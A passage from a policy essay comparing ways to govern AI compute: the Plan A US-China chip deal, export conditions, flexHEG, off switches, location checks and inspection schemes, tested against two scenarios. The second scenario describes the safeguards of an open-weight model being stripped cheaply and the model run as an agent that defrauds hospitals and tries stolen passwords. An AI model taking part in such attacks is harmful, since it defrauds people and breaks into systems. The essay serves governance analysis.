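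Disputes over the rules could also end the deal. An off switch can stop a training run that plainly breaks the rules, but the two countries could still disagree about whether a new training method breaks them. Either could then threaten to shut down the other's data centres.

### Surveillance and controlled medicines

Several critics said Plan A's chip rules would create an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replies that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax and Adderall in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register, accept inspections and guard their stock, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The system annoys doctors and patients and sometimes leads to shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14, and most people who don't make Xanax never notice the rules. Alexander thinks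 chip factories would be easier to supervise, because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them.

The comparison is fair for rules about large data centres, though it makes Plan A look worse for privacy than it is. The pharmacy database names individual patients, whereas Plan A would stop AI companies from keeping records of consumers' conversations. At present, OpenAI's staff sometimes review alarming conversations and discuss whether to call the police.

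But no foreign government can shut down an American drug factory, and inspecting drugs doesn't get harder every year. Alexander himself expects better chips and algorithms to eventually let someone train dangerous AI on a university department's computers. Anyone could then hide the necessary hardware, and stopping them might take what he calls "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Plan A is supposed to be complete before then. If safety research took longer than planned, governments would have to choose between much more intrusive searches and giving up control.

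### The costs Alexander concedes

Alexander estimates that the chip industry is now about as heavily regulated as the median American industry, and he expects Plan A to move it to around the 95th percentile. He guesses that chip prices would rise by a few percent. Since the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 percent a year, a 5 percent rise would cancel only seven weeks of that decline.

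That guess accounts for the paperwork but probably not the cap on production. The passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that permits for robots and compute will become "the expensive binding constraint", at about $200,000 per robot. It gives no price for a chip permit, but a cap that holds production well below demand would probably raise chip prices by much more than a few percent.

Alexander also concedes that there might be a temporary tax on consumer hardware, and he calls the ban on new open-weight models a "genuine cost to freedom". He doubts the ban would change much, because few companies will want to give away a leading model if training one costs $10 billion in 2030. Governments also worry that nobody can add safeguards to a model once people have downloaded it. Enforcement would apply to the big companies that train the models, so it wouldn't involve searching anyone's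 computer.

In exchange, developers would have to publish their research, so that any company with enough chips could build a comparable model. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Publishing the research would help rival companies, but not a student who can download a model today and couldn't afford to train one. Alexander also fears that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban and leave out the duty to publish. In a comment on *AI 2040*, a critical essay subtitled "Is it Actually a Deal?", a defender of Plan A says the plan would still work without the ban. Dropping the ban would remove one of the plan's clearest drawbacks.

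### The January 2026 export conditions

Alexander argues that strict chip rules needn't lead to dictatorship. As evidence, he lists five controls that he says the Trump administration quietly enacted in January 2026. The official rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), only partly supports that claim.

BIS previously refused licences by default for exports of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. Under the rule, it decides case by case, provided the exporter meets certain conditions. The chip must score below 21,000 on a measure that multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

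Much of Alexander's list matches the rule's conditions. The buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and the application must describe the buyer's physical security. An independent American laboratory must check every shipment but may test a sample, whereas Alexander says it tests all the chips. He also lists a promise not to disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without telling the US government. The rule's summary of its conditions doesn't mention model weights, so that item is uncertain.

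Other conditions protect American buyers. Exports of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of its sales in the United States or delay American orders. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) that the exports would strengthen American technology.

The conditions also apply to far fewer companies than Plan A would. They bind only exporters who want a case-by-case review, and BIS expected about 100 more applications a year. A company selling the same chips to a data centre in Ohio doesn't have to meet them. The rule is good evidence that governments can demand such checks without much protest when the buyer is Chinese, but weaker evidence that Americans would accept them for every large purchase at home.

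### Séb Krier's criticisms

Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher, complains that Plan A "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the plan would instead give society ten more years to experiment with AI and try different regulations, and that outside researchers could see the results.

More time would allow more experiments with AI, but experimenting with the rules would be harder because the United States and China would have to agree on caps, publication and off switches near the start. If one of these rules worked badly, the United States couldn't drop it without China's consent.

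Krier also objects to network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors can check it. The reply is that the US government can already look inside data centres. The president can also direct a company's work under the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, or block a model's release with export controls. The taps would let the public and other governments see what Washington can already see. That is a reasonable defence of the taps as a check on Washington. But a president who uses an emergency law has to give an order, which the company can challenge in court, whereas a tap collects data all the time.

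Krier expects the deal to replace a race between companies with a more dangerous one between states. Plan A disputes this, arguing that both states would have the equipment to slow down and to check that the other had done so. It acknowledges that one of its ideas, a heavy tax on AI persuasion, needs a better design.

Much of the disagreement is about how powerful AI will become. Krier doubts that it will transform the economy as quickly as Plan A predicts. Anyone who shares that doubt has little reason to accept the plan's drawbacks, even if its inspections and off switches worked perfectly.

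### Krueger's inference-only chips

Plan A puts the chance that governments will adopt it, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. One law he suggests would require AI companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research. A company with 250,000 chips could still use 50,000 for research, enough for the reference run.

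David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, goes much further. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026), he calls for an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium on AI development. He argues that a ban on new data centres isn't enough and that governments should control the chips themselves. They would have factories stop making chips that can train AI and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. These would also replace the chips already in use. Smugglers could still steal inference-only chips, but nobody could train a model on them.

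Krueger bases the plan on a paper he wrote with a team of 26 researchers, who estimate that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. If China hid 0.1 percent of the stock it had at the end of 2025, it would have about 2,000 H100-equivalents, and the reference run would take almost four years. If it hid the 1.5 percent that Plan A allows for, the run would take 97 days. Whether a pause succeeds could therefore depend on a difference of less than two percentage points in the share of chips that inspectors find, and the uncertainty about smuggling is much larger.

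The AI Futures Project also wants equipment that would limit existing chips to running finished models. *Plan A*, the group's list of suggestions for further work, says that some of this work has begun but more is needed. Plan A would then let companies keep training better models under supervision, whereas Krueger's proposal would stop such training indefinitely.

Inference-only chips would reduce the need for inspectors inside data centres, because even a dishonest owner couldn't use them for training. But someone would have to decide which models to approve, and the chips would have to verify that approval, probably by checking a digital signature. A government that alone held the signing key could decide which AI models everyone else was allowed to run. But if no new models could be approved, a hospital couldn't replace its diagnostic model after doctors found a dangerous mistake in it.

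## One training run under each arrangement

Plan A, flexHEG and the other arrangements are easier to compare when applied to the same case. A company in a country with no AI law has imported 50,000 AI chips and started the reference training run. On day 10, with 48 days left in the run, an engineer resigns and warns foreign officials that the company is training the model to attack power grids and plans to publish its weights.

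### Who would notice

A cluster this size is hard to hide. At the H100's maximum of 700 watts each, the chips alone would use 840,000 kilowatt-hours a day. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for BLOOM, an older language model, which is less than 1/200 as much. Infrared images could also reveal the cluster's heat.

But power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. Software can recognise AI training from a cloud company's records with 95 percent accuracy, but the company has to cooperate, and here the developer owns the chips. Foreign officials would probably already know about the data centre, but they would need the engineer to tell them what was happening inside it.

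### Who could stop it, and how fast

Foreign AI laws wouldn't apply until the company offered its model abroad. The EU could then demand tests or impose a fine, but by then anyone could have downloaded the weights. The company's own government could pass a law, but New York's RAISE Act took effect eighteen months after the legislature voted for it, enough time for the company to finish nine such runs.

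Export controls can cut off new deliveries, but chips already delivered will keep working. Investigations are also slow, and those into Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of smuggling, have lasted long enough for at least a dozen reference runs. The Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024, and Nvidia had stopped selling to it by June 2025, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The Justice Department was still investigating in December 2026, and Nvidia said it had found no proof of smuggling, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

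Plan A would be much faster. The company would have needed a licence to buy the chips and would have published the size of the run. Once the off switches were in place, the United States or China could halt the cluster within minutes of deciding to. Representative Bill Foster plans to propose an American version in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026).

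Location checks would find nothing wrong, because the chips are at the location listed in the export papers. They would help only if someone had moved the chips. Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes a recent case in which Bloomberg found Nvidia hardware in a Shanghai data centre. The server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that the servers had originally gone to a customer in Malaysia. A location check might have detected the move before the reporters did, but it couldn't have switched the servers off.

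With flexHEG, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would let the company finish, because the run uses exactly that amount. A cap of 10^25 would stop the run on day 6, before the engineer had warned anyone. A new rule written after the warning would stop the run if the chips updated every ten minutes, but it could arrive too late if they updated every three months. The company could try to tamper with its chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to alter thousands of them one by one.

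Under Buterin's soft pause, any one of the three bodies could stop the cluster by day 17 by refusing its next weekly signature, but this would also stop every other locked chip in the world. The bodies would probably hesitate to stop everyone just to stop one company.

Provable contracts could keep the run from starting if the chips accepted only programs proven to stay below a lower limit. Nobody would have to notice anything or make a decision. But the engineer's warning is about what the model can do, and no one can yet state that precisely enough for a chip to check.

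Blockchain rules for agents would do nothing at this stage, because the company owns its chips and has no agent to register. Cryptographic proofs wouldn't help much either. The company has no reason to produce one, and proving the whole run on its own chips would take more than a century. Foreign customers could later refuse a model without a proof, but the company plans to give the weights away.

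| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who carries it out | Who can change it | Who compels adoption | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory regulation | A legislature | Agencies and courts | The legislature, sometimes an agency | The state, within its reach | None before release |
| State chip control (Plan A) | The United States and China | Inspectors and off switches | Both governments together | Both governments | Stops within minutes of a decision |
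| Location checks | Congress and the Commerce Department | Chip companies, then export officials | Congress and the Commerce Department | US export law | None if the chips haven't moved |
| FlexHEG | A group of governments | The guarantee processor | Enough of the signers | Governments that regulate chip makers | Stops at a low enough cap or after an update |
| Soft pause | Governments that require the lock | Three international bodies and the locks | Whoever can replace the keys | Governments that regulate chip makers | Stops within a week, with all other locked chips |
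| Provable contracts | The author of the top contract | Secure hardware | Voters named in the meta-contract | Governments that regulate hardware makers | Never starts if above the limit |
| Blockchain rules for agents | Developers and token holders | Smart contracts | Token holders or most of the network | Nobody, unless a state requires registration | None |
| Cryptographic proofs | A customer, auditor or regulator | The developer's software and a checker | Whoever asks for the proof | Customers or a regulator | None |

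State chip control, flexHEG, the soft pause and provable contracts could all stop the run without help from the company's own government. But each depends on something manufacturers put into the chips before export, so the country that makes the chips needs a law even if the country that buys them has none.

Older chips have none of these parts, and the world's stock at the end of 2025 was enough for about 320 clusters of this size. Gomes (2026) accepts in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that such chips will run for years, and compares the transition to the phase-out of chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, when governments set stricter standards for new production and waited for the old stock to disappear. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because ozone damage built up gradually and removing most of the chemicals prevented most of the harm, whereas a single training run on old chips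 might be enough to produce a dangerous model.

### A harmful agent on a small open model

In a second case, a criminal downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, removes its safeguards and runs it as an agent on a gaming computer. The agent sends hospitals fake invoices and tries stolen passwords on their networks.

Removing the safeguards is cheap. Gomes cites Qi and colleagues, who removed them from one of OpenAI's models for less than 20 cents, using ten training examples. If the original training used a trillion tokens of text, it would take about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half a percent of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Ansari cites a warning that lowering thresholds far enough to catch small models would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work.

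None of the chip controls would apply to a gaming computer, though Plan A might restrict consumer hardware later. Police could arrest the criminal under ordinary law, but the agent could attack many hospitals before they identified the person. The EU's revised product liability rules, which Gomes describes, cover businesses that substantially modify software and sell it, so they would do little about someone who hides and sells nothing.

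The arrangements that failed to stop the training run are more useful here because they can protect the hospital. If the hospital keeps its money in a smart contract, a fake invoice has to get past the checkers before anyone pays it. The hospital could also require automated requests to include a cryptographic proof that they came from an approved model, which the criminal's altered model couldn't supply. A provable contract could block any login without valid credentials, although a stolen password might count as valid unless the rule also required a physical key.

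These defences act immediately, but only where someone has installed them, and the agent could simply move on to a hospital without them.

### Twenty hardware mechanisms by readiness

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware on a four-tier scale. Seven monitor how people use compute, six verify what they say about it, and seven enforce rules. The summary table has 26 entries because six of the mechanisms have an easier and a harder version in different tiers.

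| Tier | What it means | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | 8 | Inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | 7 | Chip registries, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | 8 | FlexHEG, proof of training, off switches |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | 3 | Several parties signing before a run can start |

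The totals are approximate because Ansari's descriptions split three more mechanisms between tiers. The ratings are also one researcher's reading of the published literature, and Ansari did not survey engineers.

The eight mechanisms that governments or companies could use now are inspections, export controls, cloud billing records, software that recognises AI training, power monitoring, analysis of trade data, cloud companies' ability to suspend customers, and legal duties to report large training runs. None needs a new part in a chip. They work well for a government supervising its own cloud companies, but much less well against a company abroad that owns its chips and admits no inspectors.

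In April, Ansari rated software-based location checks as near-term, and Nvidia released its tracking tool for general use the following month.

Ansari uses an earlier estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. Counting from April 2026 puts wide use between late 2031 and 2034. This is close to Petrie and Aarne's estimate for the integrated flexHEG, but Aarne worked on both estimates, so their agreement adds little evidence. Ansari also expects governments to lose some of their power over chip makers between about 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and developers get better at training over many sites. The controls might therefore come into wide use just as governments become less able to require them.

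### The Oxford estimate for data centres

Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They conclude that countries can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their summary table lists "no" for today and "yes" after five years of such effort.

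Their scheme would add simple verification hardware to data centres and set up a shared data centre that both sides had inspected, where software could check evidence without revealing secrets. It could probably start sooner than controls inside chips because nobody would have to wait for new AI chips to replace the old ones.

The estimate deserves some weight because Harack and colleagues assumed difficult conditions. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military uses. They are less confident about detecting and responding to a computing emergency, which is closer to the engineer's warning on day 10. Their answer for that is "no" today and only "maybe" after five years.

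The method also needs the cooperation of the inspected country. Two countries in a treaty could use it to check each other, but it wouldn't get an inspector into a country that hadn't joined.

### What could move chip makers without a law

Gomes argues that getting chip controls adopted is now a bigger obstacle than making them technically feasible. This is right for location checks. Nvidia's industry group has said chip tracking may be infeasible, but Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. Gomes's argument is weaker for flexHEG, because a government can't require a part that nobody has built.

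Gomes expects chip makers to prefer one international standard to many conflicting ones, and points out that 42 US states introduced AI bills in 2025. But laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act put no duties on chip makers, so they give Nvidia little reason to seek a common standard for chips.

Customers will pay for some of the necessary technology if it solves their own problems. In December 2025 Nvidia's *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* presented the company's monitoring software as a way to keep chips running and save power. The product also included the location check, and Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reported that Nvidia stressed it was not a "kill switch". Intel went further, selling chips with features that stay locked until the customer buys a licence. Ansari notes the similarity to a scheme in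 which an AI chip falls to 1 percent of its speed when its licence expires. Customers' payments for the extra features gave Intel a reason to build its version, but a lock that a regulator controls brings in no such income.

Insurers could offer cheaper cover to data centres with tamper-resistant chips, much as they do for buildings with sprinklers. That would encourage companies to protect against theft, because theft costs the insured company money. It would do less to encourage compliance with a cap on training, because most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people the policy doesn't cover.

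Access to foreign markets is a stronger incentive, though it exists only because export law restricted that access first. Gomes proposes lighter export restrictions for companies that build safety controls into their chips. Since 2007 the United States has made a similar bargain with some approved foreign buyers, who can receive restricted goods without a separate licence for each order in return for monitoring. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. If companies will pay that much for access, they might accept a guarantee processor that adds 5 percent to a chip's price, though Chinese customers might not.

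Nvidia's tracking tool is the best evidence that a chip maker will act before a law requires it. The tool went from optional to compulsory for some foreign customers in less than a year. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool's results will support US government audits, and Nvidia will check sites after delivery.

The timing makes the change look much less voluntary. Nvidia announced it a day before House members questioned Huang in private (Business Standard, *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*), while Congress was deciding whether to make chip security checks compulsory. In written testimony to the Senate two days later (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*), Huang said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that the government sets policy while Nvidia's job is to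 comply.
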